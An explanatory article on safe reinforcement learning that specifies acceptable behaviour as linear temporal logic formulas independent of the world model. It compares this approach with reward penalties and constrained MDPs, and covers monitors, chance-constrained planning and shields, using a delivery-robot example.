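# Specifying acceptable agent behaviour independently of the world model

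## What does it mean to fix acceptable behaviour without a world model?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions work in its environment. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements on what may happen along the way. For example, a robot should not fall down the stairs, and a controller should not let a tank overflow. One way to state such a requirement is as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. The formula classifies every conceivable course of events as acceptable or unacceptable, but does not specify how likely each one is. A separate world model gives the probabilities of what happens next after each action.

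Specifying acceptable behaviour separately from the world model is useful in practice because two engineers may disagree about how slippery a path is and still agree, in every case, on what would count as a bad trip.

For example, a delivery robot may have to reach a desk without first getting into a hazard, which means either sliding off the path or getting caught in traffic. Here g means "the robot is at the desk" and h means "the robot is in the hazard". The short route takes 3 minutes and crosses three icy cells, each of which makes h true with probability q. The long route takes 8 minutes and has one road crossing, which makes h true with probability c. Nobody knows q or c for certain, and different people will estimate them differently.

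### States, actions and histories

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple (S, A, s₀, P), where S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, s₀ is the initial state, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to one. P is the world model. For the robot, S contains the depot, the points between the icy cells, the stretches of the long route, the desk, and the places that count as hazard. The set A contains moves such as "take the short route", "carry on" and "wait". The numbers q and c appear only in P.

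Textbook versions often add a reward function and a discount factor to the tuple, but a rule about courses of events needs neither. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, a set of lecture slides by Alechina and Logan, defines the tuple with both.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its general form, it takes the history of states and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. Simpler policies use only the current state, but *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) points out that the best policy for a temporal formula depends in general on the history too. For example, a robot that must visit the post room and then the desk should turn left or right in the same corridor depending on whether it has been to the post room yet.

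Propositions and a labelling connect the MDP to logic. A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each moment. The example has two, g and h. A labelling L assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it, so L(desk) = {g}, L(ditch) = {h}, and L(depot) = ∅, the empty set. A run is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the robot moves through, and its trace is the corresponding sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …. Runs and traces are infinite by convention, so a robot that parks at the desk for good produces {g} forever.

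In the usual learning problem, as Alur and colleagues describe it, the learner knows S, A and s₀ but not P. It can reset the environment to the start, take a step and observe the resulting state, either in a simulator or on the real machine, and it can look up the labels of the states. A rule over traces does not use P, so everything it needs is available before the first experiment.

### Temporal logic on a single trace

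Temporal logic entered computer science as a way to prove programs correct. The classical approach counted a program as correct if it computed the right function of its input and then stopped. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this ignores operating systems, for which stopping is a fault. He proposed to state correctness as claims about time, either that a condition holds throughout the run (invariance) or that whenever one condition arises, another eventually follows (eventuality). He adapted two operators from an existing tense logic, F for "at some point from now on" and G for "always from now on", but did not yet include "until". His model of a system consisted of states, an initial state and a relation listing which states may follow which, with no probabilities. He remarked that it would fit robot-driving programs as well as ordinary software. In his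 proofs, the prover first extracts temporal facts from the transitions of the particular system, then reasons from those facts by logic alone, in the same way for any system. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, introduced temporal logic as a tool for reasoning about sequences of states, and reinforcement learning uses it in the same way.

The version that matters here is linear temporal logic, LTL. Its formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) and with four temporal operators. Let w = w₀ w₁ w₂ … be a trace, and let w[i…] be the part of it that starts at moment i. Then the definitions are these:

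| Formula | Reading | Holds on w when |
|---|---|---|
| p | p is true now | p is in w₀ |
| X φ | next φ | φ holds on w[1…] |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds on w[i…] for some i ≥ 0 |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds on w[i…] for every i ≥ 0 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds on w[i…] for some i ≥ 0, and φ holds on w[j…] for every j < i |

Anyone with the trace can work through the right-hand column. It contains no probabilities, policy or reference to what else might have happened.

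Many familiar tasks have short formulas in this notation. Yang and colleagues translate three classic control problems. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving an underpowered car up a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up, "eventually always up". Alechina and Logan give a rule for air travel, G((¬passport ∨ ¬ticket) → X ¬board_flight), which means that a traveller who lacks a passport or a ticket at any moment does not board at the next one.

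The robot's rule is φ = (¬h) U g. The robot must eventually reach the desk, and the hazard must be absent at every moment before then. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same pattern for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid bad states on the way.

Here are three trips, with one reading per minute.

| What happens | Trace | Verdict |
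|---|---|---|
| The robot crosses the ice and parks at the desk | ∅ ∅ ∅ {g} {g} … | acceptable |
| It slides off at the second icy cell, a passer-by puts it back, and it reaches the desk | ∅ ∅ {h} ∅ {g} {g} … | unacceptable |
| It never leaves the depot | ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ … | unacceptable |

The trip across the ice satisfies the definition of "until" with i = 3, because g is true at minute 3 and h is false at minutes 0, 1 and 2. On the trip with the passer-by, g first becomes true at minute 4, but h was true at minute 2, so no choice of i works. No i works for the robot that stays at the depot either, because g is never true. These answers don't depend on q or c, so an engineer who thinks the ice is harmless must give the same three answers as one who thinks it is treacherous.

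A successful trip on the long route gives eight empty sets and then {g}. It gets the same verdict as the quick crossing because the formula does not refer to elapsed time. (Pnueli also set aside whether a system responds within microseconds or seconds.) The formula gives a verdict even for traces that no robot could produce, such as one with {g} at minute 1. It needs no world model because it classifies every sequence that can be written down, whether or not that sequence can occur.

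A robot that reaches the desk and then slides into the ditch on its way home also satisfies φ, because "until" places no demand on anything after g. If the way home matters, the rule has to be F g ∧ G ¬h, "reach the desk at some point and never be in the hazard". *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) recommends logical specifications as a more intuitive and precise way to define behaviour than rewards. They are precise, but it is more doubtful that they are intuitive when two formulas that sound alike in English differ on half of the journey. A designer can still find that difference by comparing the formulas, before anybody has estimated how icy the path is.

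### When a violation shows

The trip with the passer-by and the stay at the depot are both unacceptable, but an observer can only establish this for the trip. Once the robot slides off at minute 2, the trip is unacceptable whatever happens afterwards. An observer can never reach that conclusion about the robot at the depot, because even at minute 5,000 it might still set off and arrive safely.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this difference exact. It treats a property as a set of infinite executions. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can bring it back into the set. For a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that lands in the set, so it is never too late to satisfy the property. G ¬h is a safety property and F g is a liveness property.

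"Until" is one of their examples of a property that is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is the intersection of one of each, which for the robot are "h does not occur before g" and "g eventually occurs". They prove that every property can be split this way. The split is useful in practice because a device that watches the robot can detect a violation of the safety property as soon as it happens, but no device can tell from observation alone that the liveness property has failed.

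If the rule instead sets a deadline, requiring the robot to arrive within 20 minutes and to avoid the hazard before then, twenty readings after the start decide every case. Yang and colleagues, following an older classification by Manna and Pnueli, call a formula finitary if there is a fixed horizon such that any two traces that agree up to it get the same verdict. "Eventually" without a deadline is a convenient abstraction, but it allows failures that nobody can observe.

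### Acceptable traces and acceptable policies

With these definitions the separation takes two lines. The set of acceptable traces is

Acc(φ) = { w : φ holds on w },

and the risk of a policy π under a world model P is

r_P(π) = Pr( trace outside Acc(φ) | P, π ).

P occurs only in the second line. Alur and colleagues use the same setup, except that their specification is a set of "desirable" label sequences rather than unacceptable ones. The value of a policy is the probability that it generates a desirable sequence, which is one minus the risk.

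The probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence of states and actions is a product with two factors for each step, the probability that the policy π picks the action given the history and the probability P(s, a, s′) that the action leads to the next state. These products determine the probabilities of all the relevant sets of infinite runs. Acc(φ) determines which traces count towards the risk, so changing P can change how probable those traces are but not which traces they are.

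*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalises the idea beyond yes-or-no formulas. It calls an objective environment-generic if the objective takes a sequence of labels (called "features" in the paper) as input instead of states and actions. For each environment, a labelling function maps states and actions to these labels. "Reach the goal" in a grid world is then the same objective on a grid of any size.

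People who share φ can still disagree about which policies the robot may follow. The natural criterion is that a policy is acceptable if its risk is at most some tolerance δ. The set of acceptable policies is then { π : r_P(π) ≤ δ }, which depends on the world model P.

Even when the rule for judging traces is fixed, the same policy can be safe in one world model and certain to break the rule in another. Yang and colleagues constructed a pair of MDPs that shows this for their 2021 paper on the limits of learning. Both MDPs have the same two actions and the same states, called start, target and dead end here. In the first MDP, repeating action a₁ for long enough leads from the start to the target, while a₂ leads to the dead end. In the second, the actions' roles are swapped. Suppose the rule is "eventually reach the target". Every trace gets the same verdict in both MDPs, but the policy "always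 a₁" has risk 0 in the first and risk 1 in the second. Two people who apply this rule but believe in different MDPs would give the agent opposite instructions.

Less extreme cases depend on the tolerance δ. In an example by Littman and colleagues, an agent can reach its goal through a bad state, or take an action that avoids that state with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent permanently stuck in another bad state. Under the rule "no bad state until the goal", the first option has risk 1 whatever p is, and the second has risk p. If δ is 0.2, someone who estimates p at 0.1 will permit the second option, but someone who estimates it at 0.3 will find no policy acceptable.

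A tolerance of zero narrows the dispute somewhat. For the hazard half of the robot's rule, the risk is zero exactly when every finite stretch that leads into h before g has probability zero, which depends only on which transitions are possible. Someone who puts q at 0.01 and someone who puts it at 0.1 then both rule out the icy route, but someone who thinks q is exactly zero still disagrees with them. This all-or-nothing standard was normal in program verification. For Alpern and Schneider, a property holds for a program if all of the program's executions lie in it. Using probabilities and a positive δ makes the standard usable on ice and roads, but also makes the answer sensitive to the numbers.

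A shared φ determines whether any completed trip was acceptable, but not whether the robot may take the short route this morning. That decision also requires a tolerance and a world model. Like φ, the tolerance is a value judgement, but the formula does not include it.

### What has to be shared

The separation rests on three conditions: a shared vocabulary of states and actions, a shared labelling, and a formula about single traces.

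A common vocabulary is needed more for the policies than for the formula. Alur and colleagues call a specification abstract when its definition uses only propositions, so it makes sense for any set of states with the right labels. But a policy takes histories of particular states and actions as its input. If one engineer models the ice as three cells and another models it as a single patch, an instruction such as "turn back after the second cell" has no meaning in the coarser model, so there is no pair of risks to compare. Saying that two people differ only in P assumes that they share the S and A on which P is defined.

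The labelling is part of the standard itself. Yang and colleagues (2021) define an LTL specification as a pair of a labelling and a formula. Suppose the robot has one wheel over the edge of the path. If one engineer's labelling puts h there and the other's does not, the same physical run produces two different traces, and the engineers can reach opposite verdicts using the same formula. Acc(φ) is the same set of label sequences for both engineers, but they disagree about which runs fall into it. More data about ice cannot resolve this disagreement, though it can look like one about risk because the engineers will report different probabilities of violation.

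Alechina and Logan describe time in LTL as linear, with only one possible future path under consideration. Each operator in the table tests a single sequence, so a trace can be judged without P. Some requirements that sound similar cannot be tested this way. "The chance of entering the hazard must stay below one in a hundred" concerns the whole distribution of traces. "The robot must at every moment still be able to get back to the depot" concerns paths that the robot did not take. A trace in which it went straight to the desk does not show whether it could have turned around on the ice at minute 2, which depends on the transitions in P.

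## Why not put the rule into the reward?

Reinforcement learning normally specifies what an agent should do with a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each step, rather than with a formula. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … of the rewards along a run. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the state, action and next state of the latest step. The obvious way to keep a robot out of a hazard is then to give it +1 for reaching the desk and −r for every minute in the hazard. If some value of r could enforce the same rule as the formula φ, φ would be unnecessary.

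Littman and colleagues think rewards are an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to specify what it should do in more than one environment. They compare a reward function to a program that takes an MDP as input and outputs a policy, with the learning algorithm as its interpreter. A program should work on every input, but designers often have to change reward values when the environment changes, then run the learning again to test them. They think rewards work best when every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as time, money or energy. Damage such as a scuffed wall is much harder to convert into minutes.

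### A penalty that depends on the world

Their example of the agent with two ways to its goal, described earlier, makes the argument exact. One way, a₁, puts the agent in a bad state for one step, scraping along a wall. The other, a₂, leaves the agent stuck in a bad state with probability p. With either choice, an agent that reaches the goal does so on its second step. Since a₁ always breaks the rule "no bad state before the goal", a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

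Now let the agent earn +1 on reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state. If the first step counts in full and each later one is discounted by a further factor γ, the expected returns are

a₁: −r + γ

a₂: (1 − p)γ − p · r(1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ).

The agent prefers a₂ when the second line is larger, which after moving the terms in r to one side means

r(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ.

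The bracket compares how much time the agent can expect to spend in bad states, after discounting. That is 1 step under a₁ and p/(1 − γ) steps under a₂. For γ = 0.8 the condition gives these thresholds:

| Slip probability p | Penalties that make the agent choose a₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | r > 0.053 |
| 0.10 | r > 0.16 |
| 0.15 | r > 0.48 |
| 0.19 | r > 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | no positive r |

Littman and colleagues give the threshold for p = 0.1 and report that no penalty works at p = 0.3. The other rows follow from the same inequality. At p = 0.3, a₂ leads to 1.5 expected discounted steps in bad states and a₁ to 1, so raising r lowers the value of a₂ more than that of a₁. Only values of r below −0.48 would work, and a negative penalty rewards the agent for hitting things.

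Changing the discount factor doesn't remove the dependence on p either. No positive penalty works once p reaches 1 − γ, so an agent with γ = 0.99 fails once the slip probability reaches 1%. A more short-sighted agent with γ = 0.5 chooses correctly at p = 0.3 for any r above 0.375, but the designer has to know p to choose γ.

Suppose one engineer believes that p is 0.05 and sets r to 0.1, while another believes that p is 0.1 and sets r to 0.2. They agree on the rule and disagree only about the world, yet they have written different standards. If the second engineer is right, the first engineer's reward makes the agent choose a₁ and break the rule on every run.

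(A later passage in the paper names a₁ as the action that the logical rule selects whatever p is. This must be a slip, since by the paper's own calculation a₁ satisfies the rule with probability zero.)

The example is about people who hold the rule and can't convey it through this kind of penalty unless they know p. Many people would choose a₁ at p = 0.3, because they would take a brief scrape over a 30% chance of being stuck for good. They disagree with the rule itself and should write a different one.

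### Counting hazards and counting bad runs

A common alternative, the constrained MDP, keeps safety out of the task reward. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to a limit ξ on the expected discounted sum of a separate safety cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations and attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward. An algorithm can therefore subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and learn from the result with familiar methods. The multiplier acts as a penalty, but it can be adjusted during training in the given environment, so the designer no longer has to guess r in advance.

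This partly answers the objection to rewards, but it doesn't help in the example at p = 0.3, because the cost is still the discounted number of steps in bad states. That number is 1.5 for a₂ and 1 for a₁, so any limit that allows a₂ also allows a₁.

Expected cost measures how much hazard there is on average, while risk, as defined for φ, measures how many runs go wrong. The two can rank policies in opposite orders, as with these two:

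| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that enter the hazard | 1% | 8% |
| Entries in each such run | 10 | 1 |
| Mean entries per run | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Risk | 0.01 | 0.08 |

B has the lower expected cost, so a limit of 0.09 on mean entries permits only B. A has the lower risk, so a tolerance δ of 0.05 permits only A. The mean is the sensible measure if every entry wears down a wheel by the same amount. But if the first entry already ruins the trip, as it does under (¬h) U g, the other nine entries in A's bad runs make no difference.

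There is a one-way connection between the two. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

Pr(at least one unsafe visit) ≤ expected number of unsafe visits,

which holds because the number of visits is at least 1 in every run that has any. Keeping the mean at or below δ therefore keeps the risk at or below δ. The price is that this test turns away good policies. With δ = 0.05 it rejects A, whose risk is only 0.01.

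The inequality also requires an undiscounted count of unsafe visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe visit at step 200 counts as about 0.13 of a visit, so a policy that enters the hazard exactly once per run, always at step 200, has an expected discounted count of about 0.13 but a risk of 1.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They want to set limits such as a maximum probability of collision during an episode. They note that a suitable cost can imply such a constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. According to bounds derived in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), working with the probability directly gives a better trade-off between performance and safety.

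The probability is harder to work with, however. According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), the set of permitted policies is generally not convex, which makes it awkward to search, and a small error in the model can move a policy from permitted to forbidden. Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work used approximations or extra assumptions instead of tackling the problem directly. So expected cost is popular more because it is easy to optimise than because it matches what designers want to require.

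### What rewards can express

Littman and colleagues admit that their example is a bit contrived, but say they have seen the same thing in large, natural state spaces. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) covers the question more generally. In one of its definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, each of which fixes one action for every state. A Markovian reward expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one.

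"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that for some tasks, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy suboptimal. The simplest example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then both actions are optimal in both states, because whether an action is optimal in one state doesn't depend on which optimal action the agent picks in the other. The two policies that use the same action everywhere are therefore optimal too, although the task forbids them. This is true for any transition probabilities and discount factor.

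A Markovian reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, for a similar reason. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markovian reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. Lists that allow all four directions also allow the agent to change direction. LTL can express the task if the propositions record the agent's moves, because "always north, or always south, or always east, or always west" is a formula about a single trace.

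To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. At nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to a few constructed cases. But random sets of policies are not the tasks that people care about, so these shares are a poor guide to how often failures occur in practice.

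Abel and colleagues also ask whether one reward can serve several environments with the same states and actions, which bears directly on separating the rule from the world model. If such a reward exists for a finite list of environments, an efficient algorithm can find it. But it may not exist, even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

In their proof, the agent starts in a state that leads to a left or a right state with equal probability, and the acceptable policies take a₁ on the left and a₂ on the right. In one environment, a₁ means "stay" and a₂ means "switch sides", so a reward for being on the left produces the right behaviour. In the other environment, the meanings are reversed, so the reward must be for being on the right. They conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will face.

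That conclusion goes further than the proof, which covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action. In this pair of environments, a reward of 1 for taking a₁ on the left or a₂ on the right works in both. But a designer can reward specific actions only if the right ones are known beforehand. Under a temporal rule they usually aren't, because the same φ requires different actions in different worlds, and the agent has to find them.

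*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective, including Markovian rewards and LTL. It treats an objective as a ranking of policies. An LTL objective ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the formula. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

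By this measure, neither LTL nor Markovian reward can express everything the other can. With LTL, a small change in policy can cause a sudden jump in value. Suppose an agent should stay in a good state forever, but its policy leaves that state with probability 0.001 at each step. It will leave eventually, so the probability of satisfying "always good" falls from 1 to 0. With a reward of 1 per good step and γ = 0.9, the return only falls from 10 to about 9.9, and no discounted Markovian reward can produce a discontinuity. But rewards can rank policies more finely. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces one trace, which a formula either accepts or rejects, so LTL can't put three such policies in strict order.

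They also show that an objective of the form "reach at least this probability, and be indifferent to anything higher" is not the expected value of any function of the run. "Risk at most δ" has this form, so neither a reward added up along the run nor a formula alone can express the tolerance δ. The designer has to state it separately in either case.

Subramani and colleagues' comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state, though they say that many but not all of the results carry over to policies that use the history. It also lets the designer choose a new reward for each environment, so rewards fall short of LTL in some respects even when the designer knows the world model exactly. It does not test whether one reward can serve people with different world models.

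### A reward with a memory

There is a good reply on behalf of rewards. In the example, the trouble comes from a reward that can't depend on whether the agent has already been in a bad state. One extra bit of memory changes that. Let the state be a pair (s, m), where m starts at 0 and switches to 1 for good when the agent enters a bad state. Pay +1 for reaching the goal with m = 0, and nothing otherwise. The expected returns become

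a₁: 0

a₂: (1 − p)γ,

and the agent chooses a₂ for every p below 1 and every γ above 0. The designer needs no estimate of p.

Littman and colleagues describe using the memory to penalise the first bad state and none of the later ones. If the agent still receives +1 for reaching the goal after a bad state, the penalty r must satisfy r > pγ/(1 − p). For γ = 0.8, that means r > 0.34 at p = 0.3 and r > 7.2 at p = 0.9. With the memory, a suitable penalty exists for every p below 1, but no single penalty works for all of them. The dependence on p disappears only if the agent receives nothing for reaching the goal after a bad state, so that the reward agrees with the rule about which runs succeed.

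The same method extends to longer formulas. A monitor built from the formula tracks the relevant history, and the learner treats each pair of environment state and monitor state as one state. In *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2019) generate the reward automatically this way because they consider it cumbersome, if possible at all, to write rewards by hand for complex, history-dependent goals. Their learner doesn't need the transition probabilities. It reads the labels and updates the monitor's state after each step.

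Memory alone is not enough if the agent still discounts. Alur and colleagues prove this for the simple task of eventually reaching a target. In their construction, one action reaches the target immediately with high probability and otherwise leads to a dead end. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent has a small probability of reaching the target at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually.

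Suppose the quick action succeeds with probability 0.9, the waiting state has a 1% chance of release per step, and the reward is +1 on arrival with γ = 0.8. The quick action is then worth 0.9 and the patient one about 0.04, even though the patient one never fails. Changing the reward does not solve the problem, because for any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities under which the best policy for the reward is not the best for the task. According to Alur and colleagues, the proof adapts easily to safety rules.

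Long-run averages avoid this. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine, a small automaton that reads the labels and issues the rewards. For a reachability task, it gives 0 on every step until the agent reaches the target and 1 on every step after that. The average reward over an endless run is then 1 if the agent ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success, whatever the transition probabilities are. For the delivery robot, the machine would give 1 on every step after a clean arrival and 0 on every step if it meets the hazard first, so the expected average would be one minus the risk.

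For the harder formula "infinitely often b", Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward machine that reads only labels works in every MDP. They left open whether a machine could work if it were tailored to the MDP's states and actions but not to its transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that such a machine exists for every LTL formula, and that rewards without memory are not sufficient in general.

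A reward can therefore express the rule, and an engineer who prefers rewards loses nothing by training the agent with one. This is more complicated than assigning a penalty to each bad state. It requires a record of what has happened so far, a reward that depends on whether the behaviour satisfies the rule, and in general a long-run average instead of a discounted sum. The designer derives all of this from the formula without choosing a penalty, so two engineers who disagree about p can use the same reward.

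## How is a safe plan computed and enforced?

A planner can compute the best permitted policy from a formula, a tolerance and a world model before the robot moves. Alternatively, a designer can let a learning agent propose actions and put a filter between the agent and the world. Both methods start by turning the formula into a monitor.

### From the formula to a risk

A monitor is a finite automaton that reads a trace one set of propositions at a time. The monitor for the robot's rule, (¬h) U g, has three states and starts in "undecided":

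| Current state | Reads g | Reads h without g | Reads neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | satisfied | violated | undecided |
| satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

On the trip with the passer-by, the monitor reads ∅ ∅ {h} ∅ {g}, switches to "violated" at the third reading and stays there. Standard algorithms translate any LTL formula into an automaton without using a world model. Formulas such as "infinitely often b" need a more complex automaton, which accepts or rejects a trace based on which states the automaton visits infinitely often.

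The next step brings in the world model by combining the monitor with the MDP. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) defines a product MDP in which each state is a pair (s, m) of an MDP state and a monitor state. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), the product moves from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with the same probability, where m′ is the monitor's state after it reads L(s′). The product has at most |S| times as many states as the monitor.

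The risk of a policy is now the probability that the product never reaches "satisfied". If the product is certain to reach either "satisfied" or "violated" eventually, this equals the probability of reaching "violated". If the robot waits at the depot forever, the product reaches neither, so the risk is 1 even though the probability of reaching "violated" is 0.

For the short route, the calculation runs backwards from the desk. Before the third icy cell, the probability of reaching "violated" is q. Before the second it is q + (1 − q)q, and before the first it is 1 − (1 − q)³. With q = 0.01, these are 0.01, 0.0199 and 0.0297. When an MDP contains loops, a program can repeat such updates until the values converge, a method called value iteration.

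### The fastest plan within the tolerance

Let δ be 0.05, and consider two world models:

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slip probability per icy cell, q | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hazard probability at the crossing, c | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Risk of the short route (3 minutes) | 0.0297 | 0.1426 |
| Risk of the long route (8 minutes) | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Under M1, the short route is both faster and safer, so the planner always chooses it. Under M2, the short route exceeds the tolerance. The obvious answer is to take the long route every time, but a robot that picks its route at random can do better on average. If it takes the short route with probability x, the problem is to

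minimise 3x + 8(1 − x)

subject to 0.1426x + 0.02(1 − x) ≤ 0.05 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The largest permitted x is 0.03/0.1226, or about 0.245, which gives a mean time of 6.8 minutes. (This counts the full 3 or 8 minutes even for trips that go wrong.)

Both lines are linear in x, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently even with very many variables. For a larger MDP, the variables are x(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in product state s. For every state s other than "satisfied" and "violated", they must obey

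Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + Σ P(s′, a′, s) · x(s′, a′),

where start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 otherwise, and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. In words, the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it. The risk constraint is

Σ x(s, a) · P(s, a, violated) ≤ δ,

and the program minimises the sum of x(s, a) times the duration of each action. The solution gives the policy directly, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Since the expected numbers of visits are finite, every run must end in "satisfied" or "violated", so the robot can't meet the constraint by waiting forever.

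### Why the best plan is random

Each route under M2 can be plotted as a point on a graph of risk against duration. Mixing the two routes gives every point on the straight line between them, and the fastest permitted plan is where this line meets the risk limit δ. A fixed penalty for risk would not find this plan. Suppose the planner adds λ minutes to a route's duration for each unit of risk and picks the lowest total. It always takes the short route when λ is below 40.8 and the long one when λ is above 40.8. At exactly 40.8, both routes and any mixture of them have the same total, so the penalty does not favour the mixture over either route alone.

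There are good reasons to forbid the random plan. Its risk is 5% only before the robot picks a route. On about one trip in four, the robot then takes a route with a known risk of 14%, nearly three times the tolerance. Over 1,000 trips, the plan leads to about 50 violations, compared with 20 if the robot always takes the long route, and saves an average of 1.2 minutes per trip. This may be acceptable if δ limits the risk for a fleet of robots over a year, but not if it limits the risk of each trip.

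If the designer rules out randomising, the plan takes the long route, which lasts 8 minutes. This plan is harder to compute, because each action in each state becomes a yes-or-no choice and the problem is no longer a linear program. The result is also less stable. As δ rises past 0.1426, the duration of the deterministic plan drops abruptly from 8 minutes to 3, whereas that of the random plan falls gradually.

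*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) extends the linear program to objectives and constraints written as temporal formulas or, more generally, as ω-regular properties, which are those a finite automaton can recognise on infinite traces. The planner maximises the probability of satisfying one formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another at or above a threshold. A designer can therefore limit the probability of entering the hazard without counting failure to arrive against that limit, whereas the single formula (¬h) U g counts both against the same limit.

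In one example, action a is always safe and reaches the target half the time, while b is more effective but leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time. If the required safety is 90%, the optimal plan takes b with probability 1/4, which makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1.

Their method builds the product of the MDP and two automata, one for each formula. It then looks for end components, which are sets of states where the agent can stay forever by choosing suitable actions. Whether a run satisfies the formulas depends on the end component where it settles, so the variables of the linear program are the probabilities of settling in each component and of moving between components.

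Wagner and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that picks one of two simpler policies at random at the start and sticks with it. The simpler policies need no memory beyond the states of the two automata. Picking at random at every step instead is not always good enough. In another example, repeating one action forever satisfies the objective, while taking the other action satisfies the constraint instead, which must hold on at least 90% of runs. An agent with any fixed chance of taking the second action at each step will eventually take it, so it never satisfies the objective. Committing to the first action on 10% of runs and the second on 90% meets the constraint and satisfies the objective as often as the constraint allows. Wagner and colleagues call such a commitment a "philosophical peculiarity". Randomising is unnecessary if the constraint must hold with probability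 1.

They also show that when two formulas are combined, translating each one separately into rewards with a memory can fail, because a run that satisfies both may receive an average reward of 0 for one of them. They solve this by adding actions with which the agent commits to one end component, and by giving the rewards only if it stays there.

When the probabilities are unknown, the paper's algorithm estimates them from observed transitions and solves the linear program for the estimated model. The policy's shortfalls on both formulas approach zero as the amount of data grows without bound, but there is no guarantee for any finite amount. The paper proves its results but does not test the algorithm in experiments.

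### Shields

A robot that follows a computed plan needs no further supervision as long as the model is right, but a learning agent does because it learns by trying actions out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues give such an agent a shield, which blocks or replaces actions that could break the specification. They adapted the idea from earlier work on software that responds continuously to its surroundings.

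The shield needs two inputs. One is a safety specification, which the designer translates into a monitor. The other is an abstraction of the environment, an automaton that describes which observations can follow which actions. The automaton contains no probabilities, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.

An algorithm combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment chooses an observation that the abstraction allows, and the system then chooses an action. The system wins if the specification is never violated. To find the states from which the system can win, the algorithm starts with all states in which no violation has occurred. It then removes every state where some observation leaves the system with no action that leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until no more can be removed. The remaining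 states form the winning region. The shield lets an action through if it leads to a state in this region, and otherwise substitutes one that does.

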